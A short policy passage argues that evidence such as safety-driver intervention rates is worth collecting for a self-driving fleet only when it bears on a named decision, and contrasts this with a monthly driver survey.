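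The evidence is most useful when a decision depends on it. Before removing the safety drivers, a company and its regulators need to know how often those drivers have had to intervene and whether remote staff could do the remaining work. A wrong answer could lead to injuries across a large fleet, so a few hundred hours of testing is a small burden by comparison. By contrast, a monthly survey of whether drivers feel in control would add paperwork and might mislead, because people can feel in control while reacting slowly.

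For every item of data they request, organisers should write down which decision a bad result would change and who would make it. Data on empty miles could affect the size of the fleet, and test scores could determine whether a driver works alone. If nobody can name such a decision, the company should not have to collect the data.
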